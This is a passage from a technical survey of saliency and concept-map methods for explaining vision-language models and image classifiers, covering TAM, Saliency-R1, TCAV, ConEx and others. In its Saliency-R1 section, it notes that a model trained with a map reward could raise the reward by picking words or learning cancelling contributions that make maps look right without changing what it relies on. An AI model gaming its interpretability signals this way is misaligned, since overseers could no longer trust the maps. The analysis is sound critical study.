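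The gradients can vanish for most words, as they do for patch tokens at the end of a vision transformer. BLIP computes the matching score from a class token at the start of the text. In each layer, the text tokens attend to each other before they attend to the image, so image information that "wing" receives in the last layer cannot reach the class token, and the last-layer map for "wing" is blank.

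One workaround computes head weights from the class token's gradients and applies them to the attention row for "wing". In the last layer, however, the resulting map shows where "wing" attended but weights the heads by their importance to the class token. Using an earlier layer avoids this problem, although Wall and colleagues' BLIP example shows that the maps change considerably from layer to layer.

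### The target when a model writes an answer

A model that generates text produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, it computes a logit for every token $t$ in its vocabulary,

$$\ell_t = w_t \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final vector at the current position and $w_t$ is a fixed weight vector for the token. To ask why the model wrote "wing", a user can take the logit of "wing" at that step as the target score. The difference between two logits gives a more specific target, such as why the model wrote "wing" instead of "tail".

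In their study of how models read charts, Dong and Crisan used the sum of the highest logits at every position in the sequence as the target. They then multiplied each attention weight by its positive gradient to get a map for each word of the question. The first word of the answer contributes only one term to the sum, so a patch can be bright for "Japan" because it affected a prediction elsewhere in the sequence.

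Dong and Crisan tested four open models and two closed ones on mini-VLAT, a 12-question test of chart reading, and ran each question ten times. ChartGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for chart questions, averaged 58%. The other open models scored between 20% and 41%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 78% and GPT-4o 93%. ChartGemma was 20 points behind the weaker closed model, so Dong and Crisan overstate its performance when they describe it as "on par" with the closed models.

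The maps are most interesting where the model answered incorrectly. When asked which city's metro system has the most stations, ChartGemma answered "Beijing", although the map was brightest on Shanghai, the correct answer. Dong and Crisan interpret such cases as the model finding the right place but failing to extract the right value. That is plausible, but their target doesn't isolate the choice between the two cities. A map of the "Shanghai" logit minus the "Beijing" logit at the answer's position would check this more directly, though city names that span several tokens would need the log-probability of the whole name.

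In another example, ChartGemma failed to work out how much the oil price rose from April to August. When the prompt listed the steps, the map put more weight on the two months and the answer was correct. Dong and Crisan also argue that maps would expose a model that had memorized the test, because such a model wouldn't identify the relevant parts of the chart. But a model could associate "Japan" in the question with the label "Japan" on the axis and still answer from memory. Dong and Crisan call their observations primarily qualitative, and they had to select a representative map when comparing models with people.

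### Interference from earlier words

Earlier words can influence both the token that the model writes and the map of that token, and the two effects need different remedies.

After "a bird with a striped", a language model may predict "wing" mostly from the text. A user can measure this by replacing the image with a blank one and recomputing the probability of "wing" with the same text. If the probability hardly falls, even a sharp saliency map explains only a small part of why the model wrote the word.

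The maps of related words also overlap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that a map for "fork" also lit up areas associated with "plate", a word earlier in the caption. Their starting point is a simple map that multiplies the final features $F_i$ of each image token by the weight vector of the output token:

$$A_{i} = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_i \cdot w_t)$$

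This method is equivalent to Grad-CAM, as Li and colleagues claim, only if the user takes the gradient at the text position and applies it to the image tokens, much like applying a class token's gradient to patches. The real gradient at these image tokens is zero, because the logit comes from the text position's own final vector. The maps therefore show which image tokens would themselves give "fork" a high logit, and these may differ from the tokens the model used to write the word.

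*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026), which applies the method to paintings, gives the example of a map for "rider" that spreads over the horse. It attributes this to the vector that produces "rider" already containing information from the word "horse". This explanation doesn't fit the method's formula, which doesn't use that vector. In most models of this kind, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens and the image usually comes before the text, so the image features are usually the same whatever text the model generates. The map more likely spreads because the image features around a horse and rider match both words.

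To remove the overlap, Li and colleagues combine the maps of earlier words into an interference map $E$, giving more weight to words related to the current one. They then subtract it:

$$\bar A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D(A - sE)\big)$$

Least squares sets the scale $s$ so that $sE$ matches $A$ as closely as possible. The filter $D$ removes isolated bright spots by averaging values near the median of each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Suppose the map for "wing" is 5 on the wing and 3 on the head, and the only earlier word, "bird", has 4 on both. The best scale is 1, so before filtering, the subtraction leaves 1 on the wing and −1 on the head. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so only the wing remains on the map.

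Subtracting the interference map contrasts words with each other, as the softmax targets for CLIP do. It can remove too much when two words describe the same thing. If "striped" and "wing" have maps of the same shape and "striped" dominates the interference map, the subtraction leaves the "wing" map almost blank. The evaluation partly hides this problem because Li and colleagues keep only the best overlap among the tokens of a phrase.

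Their main test uses captions that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. It measures how well the maps of nouns overlap the outlined objects, and how much of the image stays dark for function words such as "and":

| Method | Overlap for objects | Dark area for function words | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple map | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| With subtraction | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
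| With filter | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| With both | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |
| Attention rollout | 5.7% | 96.5% | 10.8% |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. The subtraction alone mainly darkens the maps of function words and adds only about one point of object overlap. The full method, TAM, improved the combined score on six other models, and the average gain across all seven was 8.0 points.

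Li and colleagues chose to test plausibility instead of faithfulness. They argue that covering part of the image changes the text the model writes, so there is no fixed output to compare. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping the original answer and measuring its probability under the model when the image is altered.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization* (2025) identifies another weakness of such maps. Resizing or padding the image changes how it is divided into tokens and can break up the highlighted region. The method combines evidence from several divisions and reduces interference from earlier words. The paper reports better results than existing methods on three datasets, but its evaluation is compatible with TAM's, so the same doubts about faithfulness apply.

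### Splitting the logit

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, start from the position where the model writes the token. Their method is the CLIP decomposition with the token's weight vector $w_t$ in place of the text embedding. The direct contribution of image token $p$ to the logit of token $t$ is

$$c_p = \sum_l\sum_h \alpha^{l,h}_p\; w_t \cdot \big(W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}x_p^{l}\big)$$

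where $\alpha^{l,h}_p$ is the attention weight on $p$, $x_p^l$ is its normalized vector, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Text tokens have contributions of the same form, so the method could also compare the influence of earlier words with that of the image. For the map, Gong and colleagues keep only the image tokens and set negative values to zero.

They ran deletion and insertion tests with the model's answer kept fixed. On their scale, 100 is the likelihood of the answer with the full image and 0 is its likelihood with a blank one. These results are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 COCO images:

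| Method | 5% removed | 30% removed | 15% added | 30% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 73.3 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| Logit splitting | 71.0 | 50.3 | 14.4 | 45.2 |

AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network with special rules for attention. A lower score is better after pixels are removed, and a higher score is better after they are added. Logit splitting does best on removal, while TAM does better when only 15% of the pixels are added. Attention rollout, which barely overlapped the objects in Li and colleagues' test, clearly beats TAM when 30% of the pixels are removed. The two tests used different models, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that object overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness here too. The comparison doesn't include a random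 ordering of pixels, so it doesn't show how much each method improves on chance.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps "may not be the most faithful ones" compared with gradient or perturbation methods, because the maps include only direct contributions. They accepted this limitation for speed. Generating an answer with its map took 2.6 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for TAM. They also argue that indirect contributions are minor, citing the CLIP decomposition among other work, but later measurements of indirect effects in CLIP make that less certain.

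### Following the image through the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Information about the wing may pass through the word "stripes" in the reasoning before it reaches the answer, and a map of direct contributions does not show this indirect path.

To include this route, Gong and colleagues multiply the attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens by the attention from answer tokens to reasoning tokens. If the attention from "stripes" to the wing patch is 0.3 and the attention from the answer token to "stripes" is 0.5, the route contributes 0.15. They add these products over all reasoning tokens and use the total in place of $\alpha$ in the formula for $c_p$. The final map is the sum of the maps for all answer tokens.

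Gong and colleagues describe this rollout as heuristic, and it doesn't trace an actual path through the network. Both weights come from the same layer, where the answer token attends to the reasoning token's representation from before that layer. Information that "stripes" gets from the wing in layer 10 can therefore reach the answer only in layer 11 or later. The map also leaves out all the information the answer token gets directly from the image.

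*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that existing methods underestimate the image's contribution because they follow only some of the routes through the reasoning. It also finds that ranking image and text tokens together can place relevant image regions too low. Its method, VTRACE, traces contributions through the intermediate reasoning and adjusts the scores between image and text.

### Training a model on its own maps

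Gong and colleagues built their fast maps to use in training. Their dataset has 8,080 questions about images, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response is scored on whether its answer is correct, whether it follows the right format, and what share of the map's total brightness falls inside the box. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

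The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores in the paper:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 |
| Answer and format rewards only | 67.1 |
| Map reward only | 68.0 |
| All three, with plain attention as the map | 67.8 |
| All three, with the reasoning tokens' own maps | 66.6 |
| All three, with rollout (Saliency-R1) | 68.6 |

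Adding the map reward to the answer and format rewards raised scores by 1.5 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, SalBench, which tests whether models can find the odd one out in a picture. Without SalBench, the gain is about 0.8 points. The map reward also relies on boxes drawn by people, which give the model information that the other rewards lack. Some of the improvement may come from this extra supervision, which would help even if the maps were only roughly faithful.

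The maps improved as intended. Their brightest point fell inside the box in 38.6% of test images, compared with 24.5% for the original model and 32.6% after training without the map reward. Twelve volunteers rated ten examples and gave the maps an average of 4.5 out of 5, up from 3.6. But maps score well on both measures if they look right, which is close to what the training optimized.

A model can raise its map reward without using the boxed region more. Since the reward applies to whole responses, the model can choose words whose maps happen to fall inside the box. It can also learn contributions that cancel out. If the boxed patches add 2 to a logit and a later feed-forward block subtracts 2, the map brightens while the answer stays the same. Reinforcement learning adjusted the query and value projections, which help determine the attention weights and the content that attention carries,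 so it could directly change the quantities in the map.

Gong and colleagues also argue that a model that bypasses its reasoning would get a low map reward, because little information would flow through the reasoning tokens. This doesn't follow from their formula. The reward is a share, so making the whole map ten times fainter leaves it unchanged.

There is some evidence that the training changed what the model uses. Gong and colleagues added noise either inside or outside the boxes and measured accuracy again. The headings of their results table are ambiguous, but on the most plausible reading, mild noise inside the boxes lowered accuracy by 16.4 points for Saliency-R1 and 10.0 for the original model. This suggests that the trained model relied more on the marked regions. Noise outside the boxes lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for Saliency-R1 and 6.9 for the original, which doesn't support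 their claim that the trained model became less sensitive to the background. The comparison also leaves out the model trained without the map reward, so other parts of the training may explain the difference.

The faithfulness results in the earlier table come from a model without this training, so they don't show whether the maps stay faithful after it. If someone trained a wolf classifier this way, with boxes around the animals, a map that didn't highlight the snow would no longer be good evidence that the model wasn't using it.

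## Locating concepts learned from activations

A concept often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in a layer's activation space. A user can find that direction without describing the concept in words, then look for it in a photograph's activations. Working with directions also makes it easier to distinguish whether a concept such as "striped wing" is present in the activations, where it is, and whether it affected the output. A map of the direction can help show whether and where the concept is present, but the effect on the output needs a separate measurement.

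### Directions from examples

Kim and colleagues get their concept vectors from a linear classifier. In a convolutional network, they flatten the layer's activations before training the classifier. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the vector has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries, one for each channel at each position. Stripes at the top left of a picture therefore get different weights from stripes at the bottom right, which makes the vector inconvenient for mapping where stripes appear.

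In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method. They subtract the mean activations of the random images from those of the concept images, then average the difference over all positions to get a vector with 2,048 entries, one per channel. They prefer the difference of means because earlier work found that it gives more consistent vectors than a linear classifier does.

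To measure the effect of a concept on a whole class, Kim and colleagues compute the TCAV score (TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors"). It is the fraction of the class's images in which moving the activations toward the concept raises the class score:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_{\text{class}} : \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X_{\text{class}}|}$$

The consistency check described earlier discards a concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score depends only on the signs of the concept's effects, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra image gets the same score, 1, as a concept with a large positive effect on every zebra image.

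### Directions without labels

Dictionary learning finds directions without concept examples. It collects the activation vectors of many images as the columns of a matrix $Z$ and approximates

$$Z \approx UV$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions, and $V$ gives the amount of each direction in each image. Different constraints produce different dictionaries. Principal component analysis makes the directions perpendicular, k-means assigns each image to a single direction, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (Semi-NMF) allows mixtures but no negative amounts.

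Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, applied Semi-NMF to models that caption images. For the word "dog", they took 3,693 photographs that both the model and a person had captioned using the word. They recorded the model's internal vector at the point where it wrote "dog" and decomposed these vectors into 20 directions. Some of the directions corresponded to black dogs, long-haired dogs and hot dogs.

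Each direction then needs a name. Researchers can inspect the photographs in which the direction is strongest, or pass the direction through the model's output layer and see which words become most probable.

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that produces sparse features, usually learns a much larger dictionary. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, use a common form. For a token vector $x$, it computes

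$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,r + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Each entry of $r$ is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The procedure does not require a feature to match a concept that people have a word for.

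### From a direction to a map

Once there is a direction $v$, the map takes three steps:

1. Run the photograph through the model and record the activation vector $a_i$ at each location $i$, in the layer where the direction was found.
2. Compute the projection $v \cdot a_i$ at each location and set negative values to zero.
3. Arrange the values on the layer's grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

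For a sparse autoencoder, the map uses the feature's activation at each image token instead of the projection. Neither map depends on which class the model predicts.

De Santis and colleagues' concept map is this projection with the pooled vector as $v$. It has the same formula as Grad-CAM, with the entries of the concept vector in place of the averaged gradients. They also display every map on the same fixed range, which solves a problem with most of the methods described earlier, where each map is rescaled to its own maximum. To set the range, they compute maps for the example images and summarize the high values in each. The median summary for the concept images becomes 1, and the median for the negative examples becomes 0.

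If the range runs from 2 to 10 and the map of a plain-winged bird peaks at 3, the fixed range gives that peak a brightness of (3 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.125, while rescaling each map separately would raise it to 1. The fixed range therefore lets the map give some indication of whether the concept is present, as well as where it is.

A user can also backpropagate from the sum of the projections over all locations. In the same layer, the gradient of this sum is $v$ at every location, so HiResCAM returns the projection map again. The gradient adds information only in an earlier layer or at the pixels. If the projection peaks at a location over the wing but the gradient from that location is concentrated on the head's pixels, the layer represents "striped wing" over the wing but computes it mainly from the head.

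### A concept that is located but has no effect

In a hypothetical layer with three channels, the class score for "oriole" is the sum of $2a_1 - 2a_2 + a_3$ over all locations, and the vector for "striped wing" is $v = (1, 1, 0)$.

| Location | Activations | Projection on "striped wing" | Contribution to "oriole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (3, 3, 0) | 6 | 6 − 6 + 0 = 0 |
| Head | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
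| Sky | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The concept map marks only the wing. But adding more of the concept at any location changes the class score by 2 − 2 = 0, and setting the wing's activations to zero leaves the score at 2. The layer represents the striped wing in the right place, but the concept does not affect the class score because the score's gradient is perpendicular to the concept vector.

Visual-TCAV has a separate number for the effect, the concept attribution. It applies integrated gradients to the feature maps, starting from a baseline of zeros, and keeps the positive attributions. It then weights each channel by its entry in the concept vector and each location by the concept map:

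$$\text{Attr} = \sum_i M_i \sum_k p_k\, \mathrm{IG}_{k,i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the map's brightness at location $i$, $p_k$ is the concept vector's rescaled entry for channel $k$, and $\mathrm{IG}_{k,i}$ is the attribution of channel $k$ at location $i$.

In the example, integrated gradients assign 6, −6 and 0 to the wing's three channels and 2 to the head. Discarding the negative value leaves a total of 8, of which 6 belongs to "striped wing". If "oriole" is the top class and the map reaches full brightness on the wing, the concept attribution is 0.75 out of 1, even though the concept has no net effect. Keeping the signs would give 0. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show when a concept counts against a class. Discarding negative values can also inflate the importance of concepts that the classifier ignores.

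Their validation experiment suggests that the attribution often works in practice. They trained five small networks to recognize cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a coloured square with a letter (such as "Z" for zebras) to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They then tested each network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong letter. A network that still answers correctly must rely more on the object than on the letter.

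For cucumbers and zebras, accuracy and the objects' concept attributions fell together as the share of tagged training pictures rose. The objects' TCAV scores stayed about the same for four of the five networks. These four recognized the objects in untagged pictures with 95% to 97% accuracy, so they remained sensitive to the objects even when the letter mattered more.

Concept maps can miss evidence that a network uses. The network trained on fully tagged pictures had almost no attribution for the "Z" tag because it labelled any picture without a "C" or "T" as a zebra. The absence of those tags has no location in the picture for a map to highlight.

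In larger models too, a strongly active feature can have a bright and accurate map without being important to the answer. Yao and colleagues removed 256 sparse features from Gemma, a small vision-language model from Google, as it answered questions about images. Removing the most active features changed 8.3% of the answers, while removing those with the highest estimated influence changed 38.3%.

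### Explaining an image classifier with help from a vision-language model

Many methods that combine CLIP with concept maps explain image classifiers rather than CLIP. CE-FAM, TextCAM and ConEx explain image classifiers, using vision-language models to find or name the concepts. Visual-TCAV also explains an image classifier, but doesn't use a vision-language model. A map of "striped wing" from any of these methods therefore describes the classifier's features.

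*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) adds a small branch to the classifier. The branch takes the averaged feature maps of several layers and learns to reproduce CLIP's embedding of the same image. CE-FAM can then score any phrase by taking the inner product of its text embedding with the predicted image embedding. It draws a Grad-CAM map of this score at each layer. To pick a layer, it masks the channels that matter most to the concept, one at a time, and chooses the layer where this lowers the concept score most. It measures the concept's contribution to the prediction by how much the same masking changes the class probability.

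The maps were tested on Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with outlines for many of its 1,197 concepts. A map counted as a hit if its overlap with the concept's outline, measured over many brightness thresholds, was more than halfway between that of a random map and that of a perfect one. The two competing methods link each concept to single channels.

| Method, on ResNet-50 | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Average |
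|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5% | 11.3% | 27.0% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| WWW | 15.4% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| CE-FAM | 43.6% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 25.5% | 24.7% |

Combining channels helps most with objects and makes results worse for colours. Fewer than one in five of the part maps were hits, which suggests that the methods may struggle to locate a concept like "striped wing". These figures are also inflated, because Kuroki and Yamasaki let each method submit four candidate maps and used the outline to pick the best. With one candidate, CE-FAM's average fell to 14.9%.

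The branch learns whatever helps it predict CLIP's embedding, including information that the classifier doesn't use for its labels. A good map for "green" therefore shows only that the classifier's features contain information about green, and the contribution score is needed to find out whether the classifier uses it. In one case, ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct label. Covering the yellow patches made the classifier choose the right bird. This test is better evidence than the map that yellow affected the label, because it changes the image and reruns the classifier.

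*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds words to an existing class map. For each channel of the classifier, it finds the images with the highest and lowest average activation and embeds both sets with CLIP. A linear discriminant analysis finds the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two sets. TextCAM multiplies each channel's direction by the channel's activation and its weight in the class map, adds up the results, and selects a few words whose embeddings reproduce the sum. It can also divide the class map into one map per word by assigning each channel to one of the words. For a photograph of an egret, the words included "feathered" and "long-necked".

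Words can distinguish model outputs that have nearly identical heatmaps. In a test with computer-generated cubes and balls, Zhao and colleagues trained two outputs on the same features, one for shape and one for colour. In their two example pictures, the Grad-CAM maps of both outputs covered the object and looked nearly identical. TextCAM's top word was the correct shape for the shape output and the correct colour for the colour output in all 100 images tested for each. The naming task was easy because the vocabulary had only six words, but the result shows that two properties can share a location while only one matters to a given output.

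The same paper reports that setting 175 colour-related channels, out of 2,048, to zero in a shape classifier raised its accuracy on colour-balanced images from 75.7% to 84.3%. The classifier had been trained on images in which colour predicted shape 90% of the time. A separate linear colour classifier, not TextCAM's words, picked the channels. Accuracy also rose from 87.7% to 95.3% on images with the original bias. If the two test sets differ only in how often colours match shapes, these numbers imply a rise from about 90% to 97% on images where colour indicated the correct shape. Removing a shortcut should help mainly on images where it leads to the wrong answer, so part of the gain probably has another cause. Setting 175 random channels to zero would be a useful comparison.

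### ConEx

Collecting example images for every concept is slow, and photographs of striped wings also contain heads, branches and sky. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, automate the collection and use only the relevant part of each picture. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text names, looks for them in the class's images.
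2. ConEx keeps attributes that occur in at least 15% of the images and meet a minimum for how much of the object they cover. This left 348 concepts for CUB, the bird dataset.
3. It subtracts the mean activations of 100 segments of other concepts from those of 100 segments of the target concept.
4. It averages the resulting vector over positions and projects each location's activations on it, as Visual-TCAV does.
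5. It multiplies this map by the class relevance of the concept's channels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among each unit's inputs from the last layer backwards, supplies the relevance.

In the third step, blacking out everything except the wing would create an artificial edge that, in a convolutional network, would become part of the concept vector. ConEx therefore passes the outline through the network along with the image and, at each layer, keeps only activations from inside the outline. In a vision transformer, ConEx averages the patch tokens that overlap the segment. Elisha and colleagues build vectors for both kinds of network but draw maps only for convolutional ones, because they consider localization in transformers an open problem.

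To combine the concepts into one class map, ConEx blanks out each concept's region and uses the relative fall in the class probability as the concept's weight. In the oriole example, the weight would be zero if blanking the wing also left the other class scores unchanged. But blanking a region removes everything in it, so "striped wing" can get a high weight even if the classifier relies on the wing's colour rather than its stripes.

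On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the combined map scored 59.1 for insertion (higher is better) and 8.5 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. The strongest competitor was close, at 58.0 and 9.5. When Elisha and colleagues built the vectors from whole images, following Visual-TCAV, both scores worsened by about two points. These tests scored only the combined map, so they don't show whether the map for a single concept, such as "yellow beak", is right.

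Elisha and colleagues propose two measures for individual concept vectors. Vector-concept match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activations of new segments that contain the concept. Concept-class match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the class score.

| Model | Vector-concept match, ConEx | Best competitor | Concept-class match, ConEx | Best competitor |
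|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 28.0 | 23.0 |
| ViT-Base | 0.53 | 0.42 | 18.4 | 12.3 |

The concept-class figures appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. Both measures have limitations. Vector-concept match uses only segments that contain the concept, so a vector that actually represents "bird" could match segments of striped wings well. Concept-class match measures effect, so it gives a low score to a correct vector if the classifier recognizes the concept but doesn't use it. The "striped wing" vector in the oriole example would score exactly zero.

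In one study, 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with ACE, an older method that clusters image segments. This is good evidence that people can recognize the concepts, but not that the classifier uses them.

### Maps inside a vision-language model

Parekh and colleagues' method, CoX-LMM, explains the multimodal model itself. They tested it mainly on DePALM, which compresses each image into 10 tokens and so has no grid for a map. LLaVA keeps 576 image tokens in a 24 × 24 grid, so for that model they map a concept by taking the inner product of its direction with each image token from the same layer, then enlarging the resulting map.

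Parekh and colleagues show only a few example maps and no measurements of localization. The directions come from the position where the model writes "dog", but the map applies them to image tokens, which may represent the same concept differently. Schaffer and colleagues found a severe mismatch of this kind between CLIP's patch tokens and its text embeddings. The directions also come from layer 31 of a 32-layer language model, where the image tokens have at most one layer left to influence the word. The maps can therefore suggest where a concept is but not whether it led the model to write "dog". Parekh and colleagues say they aimed to understand the model's representations, not to explain its output.

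Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and similar models, as in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) argues that the features these autoencoders learn can each respond to a single concept. Even a feature that responds to only one concept can have a map that covers most of the image, so localization needs to be tested separately.

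Yao and colleagues provide one for small versions of Qwen and Gemma. They measured the average share of image patches on which a feature was active, first for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and then for their own, called MOSAIC:

| Task | Model | Ordinary | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (VizWiz) | Qwen | 31.2% | 8.3% |
| Captions (VizWiz) | Gemma | 66.5% | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Qwen | 57.7% | 9.2% |
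| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Gemma | 95.6% | 17.8% |
| Questions (GQA) | Qwen | 68.8% | 12.0% |
| Questions (GQA) | Gemma | 76.9% | 24.6% |

In five of the six settings, a typical feature of the ordinary autoencoder was active on more than half of the image. MOSAIC groups neighbouring patches into regions and penalizes features that spread over many of them. It also trains the features to match phrases with regions, using the model's attention to pair them. MOSAIC's smaller maps are therefore partly a product of its training objective. Task performance changed only slightly when MOSAIC's reconstruction replaced the original activations, so compact features can retain most of the information these tasks need, but this doesn't prove that the original model represents its concepts so compactly.

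MOSAIC's main purpose is to trace an answer back to training data. It estimates how the loss on a test example would change if a given training example had more weight, then divides this influence among the training example's sparse features and image patches. For a photograph of cough medicine, the influential training examples shared features for medicine, bottles and a wooden surface. The resulting map shows which part of the training photograph accounts for the influence, not which part of the new photograph the answer depended on.

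Yao and colleagues then removed the test image and recomputed the influences. The rankings of training examples tended to reverse, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.56, while the rankings of features stayed fairly similar, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. The influence estimates are approximations, and Yao and colleagues list stronger validation against actual retraining as future work.

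### Wrong names and mixed directions

A map can correctly show where a direction responds in an image even if the direction has the wrong name. Names based on whole images are especially likely to be wrong. If a channel responds to reeds, the images that activate it most may nearly all contain herons, and a method like TextCAM could call it "heron". Kuroki and Yamasaki also found that CLIP tends to follow the prominent features of an image, which makes it a poor guide to fine details.

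Words decoded from a direction also describe it only roughly. For "dog" in DePALM, Parekh and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each test photograph matched the words for its most active concept. These words scored 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. They were informative, but scored only about a third of the way from random words to human captions.

A direction can also respond to several things at once. Parekh and colleagues labelled about 160 test photographs by hand to check what four of their "dog" directions responded to. They counted a direction as active when its value was above half its maximum.

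| Name of the direction | Share of active images that fit the name |
|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% |
| Black dog | 93.3% |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% |
| Bulldog | 50% |

The "bulldog" direction also responded to stuffed toys, and toys appeared among the training images that activated it most. The "brown dog" direction sometimes responded to dark dogs, but its top images did not show this. Looking at the top images can catch some naming errors but not all. The test covers only four directions and doesn't measure how many bulldogs the "bulldog" direction missed.

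Related concepts cause a similar problem even when they are named correctly. Kim and colleagues note that vectors for concepts such as brown hair and black hair are usually far from perpendicular. Suppose the vector for "striped wing" is (1, 0) and the vector for "wing" is (0.8, 0.6). A patch showing a plain wing has activations (4, 3), which is 5 times the "wing" vector. Its projection onto "striped wing" is 4, so a map of "striped wing" would be bright on a wing without stripes.

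One remedy is a relative concept vector, for which Kim and colleagues replace the random images with examples of the competing concept. We can approximate it here by the difference (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). The plain wing then scores 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and a striped wing with activations (5, 0) scores 1. Like a softmax map, the relative map depends on the concepts chosen for comparison.

Another remedy is to fit all the directions together. Semi-NMF finds the combination of directions that best reproduces the activations. For the plain wing, ignoring the sparsity penalty, that combination is 5 of "wing" and 0 of "striped wing". CoX-LMM uses this joint fit to determine which concepts are present in an image, but it computes its maps from separate inner products, so it could find "striped wing" absent and still produce a bright map for it. Computing the joint fit at each image token would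 make the maps consistent with the concepts found.

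## Maps that highlight concepts absent from the image

An attribution method returns a map for any prompt, even one that names something absent from the image. In a photograph of a dog, the map for "cat" often covers the dog. If a photograph shows an oriole with its tail out of the frame, CLIP may still give "long tail" a high score, and a map of that score will highlight a visible part of the bird. Both are cases of concept hallucination, but researchers explain them differently.

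Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute maps that highlight absent concepts to the image encoder, which can infer a concept from its usual surroundings. They propose a remedy on the image side, called CHILI. Bilgiç and colleagues attribute the problem to the text embeddings, because "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions and so their maps are similar too. Their remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, works on the text side.

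### Does the CLIP score fall when the part is missing?

To test the score, Kazmierczak and colleagues built triplets of two classes and a part that only one of them has. One triplet consists of the orchard oriole, the least auklet (a small seabird) and "long tail", which only the oriole has. They compared the CLIP score for "long tail" across photographs of orioles with a visible tail, orioles without one, and auklets. They used nine or ten triplets from each of three datasets: CUB (birds), ImageNet (everyday objects with outlined parts) and MonumAI (monuments in four architectural styles).

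| Dataset | Right class, part present | Right class, part absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the photographs without the part had the higher average score, so a score unaffected by the part would fail about half the time. The part adds 0.17 to the score on ImageNet, where the right class adds 4.36, and it adds nothing on CUB.

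The large difference between the classes supports the view that CLIP scores a part largely by association. The comparison within a class is harder to interpret because, as Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge, the photographs without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. The bird's larger size in the frame could therefore offset a drop in score from the missing tail.

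The CUB labels add another problem because they come from an object detector, not from people. One CUB part is the "brown or grayish body" of a whip-poor-will. Photographs of birds rarely leave out the body, so the detector probably missed at least some of these "absent" parts. Covering the part and scoring the same photograph again would avoid both problems.

### CHILI: keeping the heads that mark objects

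CHILI stands for Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability. It starts from the head-and-patch decomposition of the CLIP score, which gives every attention head $h$ in every layer $l$ its own patch map $A_{l,h}$ for a text. It then has three steps:

1. Replace each cell with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, written $f(A_{l,h})$. This removes isolated bright spots, which often come from high-norm tokens.
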